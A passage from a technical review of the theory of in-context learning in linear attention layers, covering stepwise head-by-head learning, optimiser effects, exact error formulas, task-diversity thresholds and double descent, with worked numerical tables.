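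In several dimensions, the relevant directions are the principal directions of the inputs, which are the eigenvectors of Λ. The inputs' variance along each direction is its eigenvalue λ_j. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that training can stand still at any point where the layer fits a subset of these directions perfectly and ignores the rest. There are 2^d possible subsets, which is 16 for d = 4 and more than a million for d = 20. But from a small initialization, training visits only d + 1 of these points. It starts with no directions fitted and adds them one at a time, in order of decreasing variance, until it has fitted all d.

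At each stop the loss stays on a plateau, whose height they calculate. After the layer has learned the first m directions, the mean squared error is

tr Λ − Σ λ_j / (1 + (1 + tr Λ/λ_j)/N),

with the sum over those m directions. For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the label variance is 1, and the formula gives these errors:

| Directions learned | Error with N = 32 | Error with very long prompts |
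|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.0 |

With very long prompts, each drop in the error equals the variance of the newly learned direction. With 32 examples, the drops are smaller and some error remains at the end. Zhang, Singh and colleagues ran six simulations with these eigenvalues, four heads and 31 examples per prompt, and the plateaus in the loss matched the formula.

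The later plateaus last longer. A head whose three parts have equal size and point along direction j follows

dc/dt = λ_j² (c² − G_j c⁵),

where G_j is the eigenvalue of G for that direction. While c is small, the second term is negligible, and the head takes off at about t = 1/(λ_j² c(0)). If all four heads start in line with their directions and at size 0.01, they take off at about 625, 1,100, 2,500 and 10,000. A direction with a quarter of the variance takes 16 times as long.

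The simulated heads started from random directions rather than from this arrangement. At each drop in the error, the key and query vectors of one head grew and turned toward the next principal direction, while the other heads hardly changed. The one-variable equation then closely matched the growth of the value weights. It assumes a form for the weights that the researchers took partly from these simulations, so for random starts the stepwise account is a well-supported approximation. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove head-by-head learning for a more restricted start, with exactly d heads that already line up with the principal directions.

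### What the layer computes on each plateau

After m steps, the partly trained layer's matrix A agrees with G⁻¹ along the first m principal directions and is zero along the rest. With long prompts, this amounts to principal component regression, which estimates the task vector only along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

Suppose the principal directions are the coordinate axes, in order of decreasing variance. The task vector is (2, −1, 1, 3) and the query input is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the correct answer is 5. With long prompts, the layer predicts 0 on the first plateau, then 2, 1, 2 and 5 after the four successive drops in average error. The second drop makes the prediction on this prompt worse, although each drop lowers the average error over all prompts.

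Ordinary principal component regression finds the directions from the data it is given, whereas the attention layer has learned them from the input distribution of the training prompts and stores them in its keys and queries. The layer would therefore use the same directions for a prompt whose inputs varied differently.

### When the steps disappear

The number of steps depends on the rank of the heads. In a head of rank R, one value weight multiplies R pairs of key and query vectors. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained layers with eight-dimensional inputs and changed only the rank. The loss had eight plateaus with rank 1, four clear ones with rank 2, and two with rank 4. A head learns its first direction slowly because the value weight also has to grow from near zero. Once it has grown, it strengthens the gradients of the head's other keys and queries, which then learn their directions with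 little or no delay.

By the same reasoning, a head with full-size key and query matrices should have only the first plateau. This may explain an apparent conflict with *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, which reports similar training dynamics for merged and separate matrices when there are few training prompts. That comparison uses linear attention with a single head, so training cannot go through heads one after another.

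The direction of the starting weights also matters. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* starts from key and query matrices that are small multiples of the identity. Their principal directions then stay fixed during training, and only the strength along each direction changes. This start removes the part of training in which a randomly oriented head has to turn toward a direction.

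Larger initial weights shorten every plateau. With the largest initial weights that Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve for both merged and separate weights. Practical initialisations often lie between very small and very large weights, and the intermediate runs looked like a mixture of smooth decay and sudden drops. So even when a loss curve has no visible steps, the layer may have learned some directions well before others.

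### An optimiser that learns all heads together

The analysis so far covers plain gradient descent, which few large models are trained with. One recent alternative is Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. The update to each weight matrix is a combination of directions with different strengths, called singular values. Muon makes all the nonzero strengths approximately equal, so directions with a weak gradient move about as fast as those with a strong one.

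Dragutinović and colleagues analysed spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, on the same regression task with separate keys and queries. It equalises the strengths exactly and omits Muon's momentum, the running average of past gradients. They assume that the number of heads equals d and that the small starting weights line up with the principal directions. Under these assumptions, training doesn't pass near the points where gradient flow slows down, and the keys, queries and values of all heads grow together at the same constant speed.

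With long prompts, the head for direction j finishes after a time proportional to λ_j^(−1/3). The exponent is −1/3 because the product of the three weights must reach 1/λ_j, so each weight must reach the cube root of that number, and all of them grow at the same speed. For eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1, the slowest head takes 1.6 times as long as the fastest, compared with 16 times as long under gradient flow.

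Until the first head finishes, all heads have the same size, so A is a multiple of the identity that grows with time. During this period, the half-trained layer makes the same prediction as one plain gradient step, with no correction for unequal variances. It never goes through the stages of principal component regression.

In this regression problem, the choice of optimiser does not affect the final error, since every optimal setting of the weights gives the same predictions. The order of learning can matter when different solutions fit the training data equally well. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a two-layer softmax transformer that had to continue sequences around a cycle of eight numbers. In training, the sequences advanced by 1, 2 or 3 places or went back by 1 or 3. A model trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of data,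 continued unseen sequences that went back by 2 almost as well as those that advanced by 2. A model trained with full Muon did poorly on the unseen sequences. The result fits their view that learning one thing at a time helps a model find shared structure, but it comes from a small artificial task with a single step size held out.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends the analysis to sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that takes its gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. The paper derives equations for the early phase of training, using the two-layer network for merged weights and the one-active-head picture for separate ones.

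### Relaxing the conditions of the theorem

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett left two extensions of their theorem to later work, one to more general starting points and the other to stochastic gradient descent with steps of finite size. There has been more progress on the first. Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out that, because the merged layer is equivalent to a linear network, existing convergence proofs for deep linear networks also give a guarantee for layers with many heads. This guarantee still depends on the starting conditions assumed in those proofs.

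With steps of finite size, training can fail to settle at the optimum for two reasons. First, the learning rate η can be too large. In the one-dimensional example with equal weights, each gradient descent step near the optimum multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − 2η, so training converges if η is below 1 and overshoots by more each time if η is above 1. Second, even the optimal layer makes errors on individual prompts because S varies between them, so each random batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction. With a fixed learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating around the optimum.

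*Exact learning dynamics of in-context learning in linear transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) derives exact equations for stochastic training. Bai and Huang describe this result as a closed-form account for vector labels that holds at finite sizes, not only in the limit of large ones. Bai and Huang replace the population loss with a loss on a finite set of prompts, and the error on new prompts can then rise during training. But their analysis relies on the fixed value weight, which makes the loss convex and removes the difficulty that the convergence theorem was meant to overcome.

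Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also prove convergence when the inputs in each prompt have their own random diagonal covariance matrix, provided the initialization satisfies a similar bound. Training then converges to a single compromise matrix for all prompts. For softmax attention, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* obtains global convergence using preconditioning, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares softmax training on finite prompts with linear attention on infinitely long ones.

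Label noise would be easy to add to the original theorem, because it only adds ρ/N to the diagonal of G in the equations of motion, and every step of the proof still works. Replacing the Gaussian inputs is harder, because the proof repeatedly uses the fact that G and Λ have the same principal directions. The stepwise account of learning also relies on this fact, which holds for Gaussian inputs because of their formula for fourth moments. For other distributions, the matrix that replaces G may have different principal directions from Λ. If it does, the equations no longer separate into one equation per direction.

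## The prediction error that remains after training

Gradient flow takes the reduced layer to A = G⁻¹, the best single matrix for its training prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett give an exact formula for the prediction error that remains with this matrix. On noiseless problems that least squares solves perfectly, the trained layer still has substantial error unless its prompts are many times longer than the input dimension. If the input covariance varies between prompts, some error remains however long the prompts are.

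### Three sources of error

The formula describes a layer that trained on noiseless linear prompts with N examples and now receives prompts with M examples. The test inputs must have the same Gaussian distribution as the training inputs, but the labels may follow almost any rule. Let a be the weight vector of the best linear predictor for the test prompt, which equals Λ⁻¹E[yx], and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the product yx. The expected squared error is then the sum of three terms:

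E(y_q − a·x_q)²

+ (1/M) tr(Σ G⁻² Λ)

+ (1/N²) aᵀ G⁻² Λ (Λ + tr(Λ) I)² a.

To see where they come from, compare three weight vectors. The best linear predictor uses a. The layer uses Aβ, which varies from prompt to prompt because β does. Since β is Λa on average, the layer's weight vector is on average b = G⁻¹Λa. The error on a query splits accordingly:

y_q − x_q·Aβ = (y_q − a·x_q) + (a − b)·x_q + (b − Aβ)·x_q.

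When we square this and average it, the cross terms are zero and only the three squared terms remain. The first difference is uncorrelated with x_q because a is the least-squares choice. The last difference averages to zero over the prompt's examples, which are independent of the query.

The first term of the formula is the error of the best linear predictor. For linear labels, this error equals the noise variance ρ.

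The second term comes from the randomness of β. Because β is an average of M products y_i x_i, its covariance is Σ/M, so this term falls as 1/M. The term remains even when the labels are exact, because the inputs still vary between prompts.

The third term comes from the gap between b and a. Training on prompts of length N produces the matrix G⁻¹, and G exceeds Λ by (Λ + tr(Λ) I)/N, so the layer shrinks its estimates. This term does not depend on the test length M. A longer test prompt brings β closer to Λa, but the layer still multiplies β by G⁻¹.

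For the two-dimensional layer trained on prompts with three examples, the best A is half the identity. If the task vector is (2, −1), β converges to (2, −1) as the prompt grows. The layer's prediction for the query (3, 2) then converges to 2, although the correct answer is 4. Halving β reduces the average error with three examples, because β is unreliable, but causes this error when β is exact.

The last two terms vanish only when both lengths grow. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* studies this limit and shows that, with infinitely long prompts, gradient flow on linear attention reaches the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

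### Twenty dimensions

Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions (Λ = I) and the labels are noiseless. G is then the identity times (N + d + 1)/N, and the normalised error, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, becomes

[(d + 1)N²/M + (d + 1)²] / (N + d + 1)².

This holds for every task vector separately, since both the error and the label variance are proportional to |w|². If the test prompts are as long as the training prompts, it simplifies to

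(d + 1) / (N + d + 1).

For d = 20 this gives the following errors, with least squares on N examples for comparison.

| N | Layer, M = N | Layer, M unlimited | Least squares, N examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The layer with N = 40 has an error of 0.34, while the small GPT-2-type transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 after the same number of examples. To reach 0.01, the layer would need 2,079 examples in every prompt, both in training and at test.

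About two thirds of the 0.34 comes from the variation of β and the rest from shrinkage. Lengthening only the test prompts reduces the first part toward zero, so the total error falls to 0.21 with 100 examples and 0.13 with 1,000. It can't fall below 0.12 because the layer shrinks its estimates, multiplying each by 40/61. Even on an endless prompt it would predict only 66% of the correct answer, and the missing 34%, squared, is 0.12.

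Lengthening only the training prompts can increase the error. At M = 40, a layer trained with N = 100 has an error of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for a layer trained with N = 40. As N grows without limit, the error tends to (d + 1)/M, which is 0.53 for 40 examples and 2.1 for 10, twice the error of always predicting zero. For any test length, the error is lowest when the training prompts have that same length, because G⁻¹ is by definition the best matrix for prompts with N examples.

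This qualifies the way Zhang and colleagues summarise their theorem. They write that the error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², and so decreases faster with the training length than with the test length. That is true of their upper bound, which they obtain by replacing G with the smaller matrix Λ. For Λ = I the normalised bound is

(d + 1)/M + (d + 1)²/N².

Replacing G removes the shrinkage from the formula, so the bound doesn't capture how the second term of the exact error grows with N. The bound is also loose for short prompts. In 20 dimensions with M = N, the bound is 2.15 at 20 examples, where the true error is 0.51, and 0.80 at 40 examples, where the true error is 0.34. By 100 examples the two are closer, at 0.25 and 0.17.

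The bound does serve to state a general guarantee. In the terminology of Zhang and colleagues, a model "in-context learns" a class of functions up to error η if long enough prompts bring its error below η + ε, for any ε > 0. The trained layer does this for linear functions with

η = (1 + 2d + c d²) tr Λ / N²,

where c is the ratio of the largest input variance to the smallest. In the example with d = 20 and N = 40, η is 0.28 of the label variance, and the guarantee promises an error of at most 0.38 from 210 examples on. The exact error at that length is 0.16.

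The ratio c enters because shrinkage is strongest in directions with little variance. In the earlier example with input variances 1 and 0.1, if test prompts are infinitely long, each training prompt must contain 19 examples for the layer to recover 90% of the first coordinate of w, and 108 to recover 90% of the second.

### Why one matrix is not enough

Least squares multiplies β by the inverse of S, the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples in the prompt. The layer instead uses the same fixed matrix A for all prompts, which amounts to using an average inverse.

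How much this matters depends on how far S differs from its average. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and Λ = I, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of S lie between roughly 0.09 and 2.9, with a mean of 1. The layer multiplies all of them by 0.66, so it recovers only about 6% of the task vector's component along the direction the examples cover least, and overshoots to about 190% along the direction they cover most. A larger multiplier would reduce the error in the first direction but increase it in the second. Least squares avoids this trade-off because it divides by each eigenvalue separately.

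*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) generalizes this limit to L linear attention layers, whose output is a polynomial of degree at most L in the prompt's covariance. For a single layer and Λ = I, the polynomial is a straight line through the origin, and training sets its slope. Ideally, the line would equal 1 at every eigenvalue of S, which is possible only if the eigenvalues are all equal. Longer prompts help because they bring the eigenvalues closer together. With 1,000 examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between about 0.74 and 1.30, so a single slope can keep the line fairly close to 1 at all of them.

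### Noisy labels and ridge regression

Least squares is a demanding standard because it predicts noiseless labels perfectly. With noisy labels, even the Bayes-optimal ridge regression makes errors. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, compare ridge regression with the best reduced layer for noisy training prompts. They write in the abstract that the trained layer "closely matches the Bayes optimal algorithm", though how closely depends on the amount of noise.

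Scale the inputs so that the labels would have variance 1 without noise, and let e be the excess error, meaning the squared error beyond the unavoidable ρ. Write α for N/d, the number of examples per dimension, and let d be large. With unlimited training data and M = N, the exact results of Lu and colleagues for the two methods then take a similar form:

layer: 1/e = 1 + α/(ρ + 1)

ridge: 1/e = 1 + α/(ρ + e).

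The minimum error that Wu and colleagues derive for finite d leads to the same equation for the layer.

The two equations differ only in the effective noise in each example. The layer estimates each coordinate of w by averaging, over the examples, the product of the label and that coordinate of the input. The other coordinates also contribute to each label, and in this average their contributions act as noise of variance 1, in addition to the real noise ρ. Ridge regression estimates all coordinates jointly, so it can subtract most of these contributions, and only the part it has not learned, e, still acts as noise.

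| Noise ρ | Layer, N = 2d | Ridge, N = 2d | Layer, N = 5d | Ridge, N = 5d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The layer is almost as accurate as ridge regression when the labels are mostly noise. It is far less accurate when they are mostly signal, and longer prompts widen the relative gap. As α grows, the ratio of the layer's excess error to ridge regression's approaches 1 + 1/ρ, which is 2 for ρ = 1 and 101 for ρ = 0.01.

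Wu and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. They assume that the signal is at most a constant multiple of the noise, and prove that when M is close to N, the layer's excess error is of the same order as that of ridge regression. The two errors can still differ by a constant factor, which grows with the signal-to-noise ratio. Their result therefore supports near-optimality for noisy problems but does not apply to the noiseless ones that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett study.

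The analysis also covers test prompts that are much shorter than the training prompts. If the input variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the excess error is M^(−1/2) for ridge regression and N^(1/2)/M for the layer, up to constant factors. When the training prompts are 100 times as long as the test prompts, the layer's error is therefore about 10 times that of ridge regression. The penalty in ridge regression, relative to the data, is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the prompt, so it is stronger when there are few examples. The layer applies the weaker shrinkage suited to long prompts, which lets too much of the noise in β into its prediction. If each variance is instead half the previous one, the errors are of order (log M)/M for ridge regression and (log N)/M for the layer, which is a much smaller gap.

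### When every prompt has its own covariance

So far Λ has been the same in every prompt, and S has approached Λ as prompts grew longer. In the random-covariance version of their theorem, Zhang and colleagues draw a new diagonal Λ with independent entries for each prompt, and the prompt's examples and query share that Λ. They draw test prompts the same way, so the result concerns error on the training distribution, unlike the case where a fixed covariance changes at test time.

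The compromise matrix that gradient flow reaches, again a global minimum, is

A = E[Λ²] (E[G_Λ Λ²])⁻¹,

where G_Λ is the matrix G computed from the prompt's own Λ, and E averages over the draws of Λ. For very long training prompts G_Λ becomes Λ, and each diagonal entry of A becomes E[λ²]/E[λ³], where λ is the random variance of that coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, draw the variances from the exponential distribution with mean 1, for which E[λ²] = 2 and E[λ³] = 6, so A is one third of the identity. On an infinitely long test prompt, coordinate j of β is λ_j w_j, and the layer estimates w_j as λ_j w_j/3. Since λ_j has mean 1, the average prediction for a given query is a third of the correct answer.

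That average holds the query fixed while the variances change. In a real prompt the query has the same variances as the examples, so its large coordinates tend to be those with a large λ_j, and the expected squared error has to give them more weight. Coordinate j of the query has mean square λ_j, and the layer misses a fraction 1 − λ_j/3 of w_j. The squared error per coordinate, for task vectors with variance 1, is therefore

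E[λ(1 − λ/3)²] = E[λ] − (2/3)E[λ²] + (1/9)E[λ³] = 1 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 1/3.

The label variance per coordinate is E[λ] = 1, so the normalised error is also 1/3. It equals the average prediction factor by a coincidence of the exponential distribution.

Training settles on a matrix that gets the average prediction very wrong because correcting the average would increase the error. Setting A to the identity, the inverse of the average covariance, would make the average prediction correct, but the normalised error would be E[λ(1 − λ)²] = 3, three times the error of always predicting zero. Coordinates with unusually large variances cause this, because they have large values in the query and the layer overestimates their weights by the factor λ_j. The best A gives exact estimates at λ_j = 3 and underestimates the weights of coordinates with smaller variances, which are more common.

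Finite prompts add the kinds of error described earlier. The minimum loss that Zhang and colleagues derive gives these normalised errors for d = 20 and M = N:

| N | Same covariance in all prompts (Λ = I) | Exponential variances, redrawn for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.33 |

Least squares would have no error in either column. In the second column, the layer's error remains even though training has reached the best possible weights for the training distribution, with unlimited data and prompts of unlimited length. Convergence to a global minimum guarantees only that no other weights of the same layer do better, and here the error at that minimum is high. The GPT-2-type transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on such prompts did better, so the error is due to the single linear layer rather than the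 task.

The exponential distribution is a harsh example, because its variances often differ by a factor of 10 or more. For any other distribution, the same calculation gives a normalised error of

1 − (E[λ²])² / (E[λ] E[λ³])

with unlimited prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is zero only if λ never varies. If each variance is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the error is 0.11, about as much as remains in the fixed-covariance example when the layer trains on 40 examples per prompt and then receives an endless one.

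## Training on finitely many prompts and tasks

So far the layer has trained on unlimited prompts, each with a newly drawn task vector. A real training set contains only n prompts, which use only k distinct tasks. If n is too small, the layer fits chance features of those prompts. If k is too small, the layer can do well on its training tasks and still fail on new ones, however many prompts it trains on.

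### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues isolated the effect of k by drawing k task vectors once, from an eight-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and training an eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer on prompts that each used one of them. Every prompt had new inputs and new label noise with variance 0.25. Each prompt contained 16 input-label pairs, and the model predicted each label from the examples before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in all.

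They compared the model with the two Bayes-optimal predictors described earlier. The list predictor averages the training tasks with weights proportional to exp(−R_j/2ρ) and is optimal on those tasks. Ridge regression with λ = ρ is optimal on new tasks.

The list predictor and ridge regression give different predictions on the opening prompt, whose true task vector is (2, −1). Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the list contains (2, −1) and (1, 0). The squared errors of these tasks on the three examples are 0 and 2, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.018, and the list predictor predicts 3.98 for the query (3, 2). If the list contains (−1, 2) instead of (2, −1), almost all the weight goes to (1, 0), and the prediction drops to 3.00. Ridge regression does not use the list and predicts 3.51 in both cases.

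The transformer matched the list predictor only up to about 64 training tasks. With more, it did much better than the list predictor on new tasks. To find where the model switches from the list predictor to ridge regression, the researchers held k fixed and increased the number of prompts per task by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024. More training on the same tasks should bring the model closer to the list predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. It did so with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on, the extra prompts brought the model closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of steps rather than the batch size gave the same threshold.

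Just above the threshold, each task still occurred in about 4,000 prompts at the smallest batch size, and the list predictor remained far worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The transformer matched ridge regression even on task vectors halfway between two training tasks. In doing so, it had a higher training loss than the list predictor would have had, hence the term "non-Bayesian" for this in-context learning in the paper's title.

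Raventós and colleagues tested whether these models had failed to learn their lists only because training was too short. They used a smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Below the threshold, the model's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away. Above it, they kept approaching ridge regression, and training four times as long did not move the threshold. The researchers also tested whether the model had stored a blurred version of the list, by comparing it with a predictor that replaces each task on the list with a small Gaussian cloud. The transformer had a lower error than this predictor, even when the width of the clouds was tuned for new tasks.

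### Training as a regression across prompts

These experiments do not explain why a threshold exists. Lu and colleagues study this question for the linear attention layer, where they can calculate the in-distribution error and the new-task error after training on n prompts and k tasks.

Their layer's prediction is linear in the d² + d entries of A and the extra column r, so a vector z of d² + d features sums up each training prompt: the products of the coordinates of x_q and β, and the coordinates of x_q multiplied by the average squared label s. Training is then a single ridge regression in which whole prompts take the place of examples. With θ as the list of weights and y_μ as the hidden label of prompt μ, it minimises

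Σ_μ (y_μ − θ·z_μ)² + (n/d) λ|θ|².

The solution has the same form as ridge regression within a prompt:

θ = (Σ_μ z_μ z_μᵀ + (n/d) λI)⁻¹ Σ_μ y_μ z_μ.

The exact errors are derived in the limit where d grows while three ratios stay fixed: α = N/d, κ = k/d and τ = n/d², where N is the number of examples per prompt, k the number of training tasks and n the number of training prompts. N has to grow with d because each prompt's task vector has d unknown coordinates. k has to grow with d because fewer than d task vectors cannot span the space of possible new tasks. n has to grow with d² because the layer has about d² weights to fit. For d = 100, setting α = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 1 means 200 examples per prompt, 100 tasks and 10,000 prompts.

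Most of their results concern the limit as the penalty λ goes to zero. When n is smaller than the number of weights, many settings fit every training prompt exactly, and this limit gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on θ from zero ends at the same point. Each step adds a linear combination of the vectors z_μ, so the weights are always such a combination, and only one exact fit has that form. The argument extends to a merged layer with factors c and B if the trained part of W_KQ starts near zero and training reaches an exact fit, because c only rescales the gradient. It does not extend to separate key and query matrices.

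Lu and colleagues describe their derivation as heuristic. Its main step replaces a random matrix, built from the features of all n prompts, with a simpler deterministic one. They list the approximation errors this introduces but do not prove that all of them vanish. They also draw task vectors from a sphere instead of a Gaussian to simplify the calculation, and report that this makes no visible difference above about 80 dimensions. Simulations of the layer at d = 100 closely follow the predicted curves, so there is little reason to doubt the formulas for this model.

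### More prompts can raise the error

Suppose first that tasks are plentiful and prompts are very long. The error, including the noise variance ρ, is then

1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1,

where the labels would have variance 1 without noise. With fewer prompts than weights, the data determine only a fraction τ of the directions in the space of weights, and the rest stay at zero. This accounts for the term 1 − τ. The other term comes from noise. An exact fit has to reproduce the noise in every training label, and as n approaches the number of weights, it needs larger and larger weights to do so. At τ = 1 the error is infinite. Beyond that point there are more prompts than weights, the fit can no longer be exact, and the noise begins to average out. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

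With shorter prompts, the peak appears even without label noise. For plentiful tasks and τ > 1, the general formula of Lu and colleagues simplifies to

error = (error with unlimited prompts) · τ/(τ − 1).

The part of each label that even the best layer cannot predict has the same effect as noise. When N = 2d and the labels have no noise, this part accounts for a third of the label variance.

| τ | Training prompts for d = 100 | Error, very long prompts, ρ = 0.01 | Error, N = 2d, no noise |
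|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 10,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 0.11 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 0.01 | 0.33 |

In the last column, training on 5,000 prompts gives no improvement over always predicting zero, and training on 9,000 gives an error more than three times as large. To come within 10% of the error it would have with unlimited prompts, the layer needs 11 prompts per weight (τ = 11). For d = 20 that is 4,400 prompts, far fewer than the 32 million that Garg and colleagues used for their transformer.

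The infinite peak requires training to convergence on a fixed set of prompts without a penalty. Lu and colleagues show that increasing the penalty strength λ flattens the peak. They also point out that large language models rarely see the same data twice during training, and they consider double descent unlikely in that setting.

### How the error changes during training

The ridge formula gives only the end point of training. Bai and Huang follow the weights from the start. In their model every prompt has its own task, so n and k are equal. Because the value weight is fixed, gradient flow separates into independent equations, one for each eigenvector of the matrix H, the average of z zᵀ over the training prompts. If the weights start at zero, the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h is

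θ_h(t) = b/(h + λ) · (1 − e^(−(h + λ)t)),

where b is the component of the average of yz along that eigenvector, and λ is now the weight decay in their loss. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the weights reach a ridge solution. The formula uses the actual training prompts, so it describes individual training runs as well as averages. The training and test losses that they computed from it matched gradient descent simulations.

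It also helps to explain the peak at τ = 1. Noise in the labels affects b for every eigenvector, and without weight decay the final weight is b/h, so small eigenvalues amplify the noise. With r fixed at zero, Bai and Huang find that the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result for large random matrices. Under this law, the smallest eigenvalue for τ > 1 is (1 − 1/√τ)² times the average. This factor is 0.086 for τ = 2, 0.002 for τ = 1.1 and zero for τ = 1. In a simulation with d = 10 and 100 prompts, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue was about 10⁻⁷, and the gap between test and training error peaked at this number of prompts.

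The directions that amplify noise most are also the slowest to learn, because the weight along each direction approaches its final value at rate h. At τ = 1.1, the slowest direction takes about 460 times as long to learn as one with the average eigenvalue. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as adding a penalty.

Bai and Huang trained one layer on 10 prompts and another on 100, with 10-dimensional inputs, 100 examples per prompt and weight decay of 0.01. The training loss fell in both cases. The test loss fell with 100 prompts but rose from early in training with 10, even though the layer learned those 10 prompts almost perfectly. The column r is a likely cause. With their scaling of the inputs, the features that belong to r have about ten times the squared size of those that belong to A, so training uses them first. These features contain the average squared label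 but nothing about the direction of w, so they cannot help with a new task. There are ten of them, just enough to fit ten prompts.

As the number of prompts increased, the trained matrix came closer to a multiple of the identity, which is the correct solution for these inputs. Bai and Huang describe this as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. They place the boundary where the test error is six times the training error, but call this a rough estimate and do not claim a sharp transition. Because each new prompt also adds a task, their experiment can't separate the effect of too few prompts from that of too few tasks.

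### A single pass over the data

Wu and colleagues also give every prompt its own task, but they use each prompt only once. They train A directly by stochastic gradient descent, with one step per prompt and a step size that shrinks geometrically. Their theorem bounds the excess error, which is the error above that of the best A, by a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the error that would remain if the same steps followed the population loss, and it decreases exponentially. The second comes from the randomness of the prompts and is

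(label variance) · D_eff / T_eff, where T_eff = n/log n.

The effective dimension D_eff is a sum with one term for each entry of A, when A is written in the basis of the inputs' principal directions. An entry's term is 1 if training has had enough data to change the entry substantially, and close to 0 if the inputs vary so little in the corresponding directions that it has barely changed. D_eff can therefore be much smaller than d².

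They conclude that training needs only "a small number of independent tasks", and that this number does not even depend on the dimension. How far this holds depends on the inputs. If each input variance is half the previous one, the bound is of order (N² + log² T_eff)/T_eff. This does not contain d, so adding more low-variance dimensions does not worsen the bound. But if all directions have equal variance, D_eff grows to d², and the bound is of order d²/n up to logarithms. By this bound, a thousand-dimensional problem needs more than a million prompts.

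For equal variances, the bound agrees well with the exact theory. When N is smaller than d and the noise is comparable to the signal, an untrained layer that always predicts zero has an excess error of order N/d. The bound falls below this only when n exceeds about d³/N. The exact formula of Lu and colleagues gives the same condition, although it describes a fit to convergence and the bound describes a single pass. Training therefore needs more prompts when they are short, because each one contains less information about the right A.

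This excess error adds to the error of the best layer, which is near Bayes-optimal at the training prompt length only if the labels are noisy enough. Wu and colleagues present their results as a theoretical justification for the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but those experiments reuse a fixed list of tasks. In the theorem's setting, each prompt adds a new task, so a layer can't be trained on plenty of prompts but too few tasks.

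### What a short list of tasks does to the layer

To isolate the number of tasks, suppose that the number of prompts is unlimited but that they all use the same k task vectors. The best A then depends on the list only through the matrix

R = (1/k) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ,

apart from a small effect of the average task. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, with Λ = I, the equations of Lu and colleagues lead to

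A = R(R + qI)⁻¹, where q = (1 + ρ)/α.

Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue v, the layer multiplies β by v/(v + q), so it shrinks its estimate most in directions where the training tasks were small. If k is less than d, the tasks span only k dimensions. In the remaining d − k directions, v is zero, so the layer's estimate is also zero.

As prompts become very long, q goes to zero, and the multiplier becomes 1 in every direction that the training tasks span and 0 in every other direction. On average, a fraction κ of a new task's squared length lies in the spanned directions, and the layer's predictions omit the rest. The gap between new-task error and in-distribution error is therefore 1 − κ for small noise, or half the label variance at κ = 0.5. At κ = 1 the training tasks span the whole space and the gap disappears. Lu and colleagues derive this sharp transition by letting the length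 and number of prompts grow together.

With prompts of ordinary length, the change is gradual. For N = 2d, no noise and unlimited prompts, their formulas give:

| κ | Tasks for d = 100 | In-distribution error | New-task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 |

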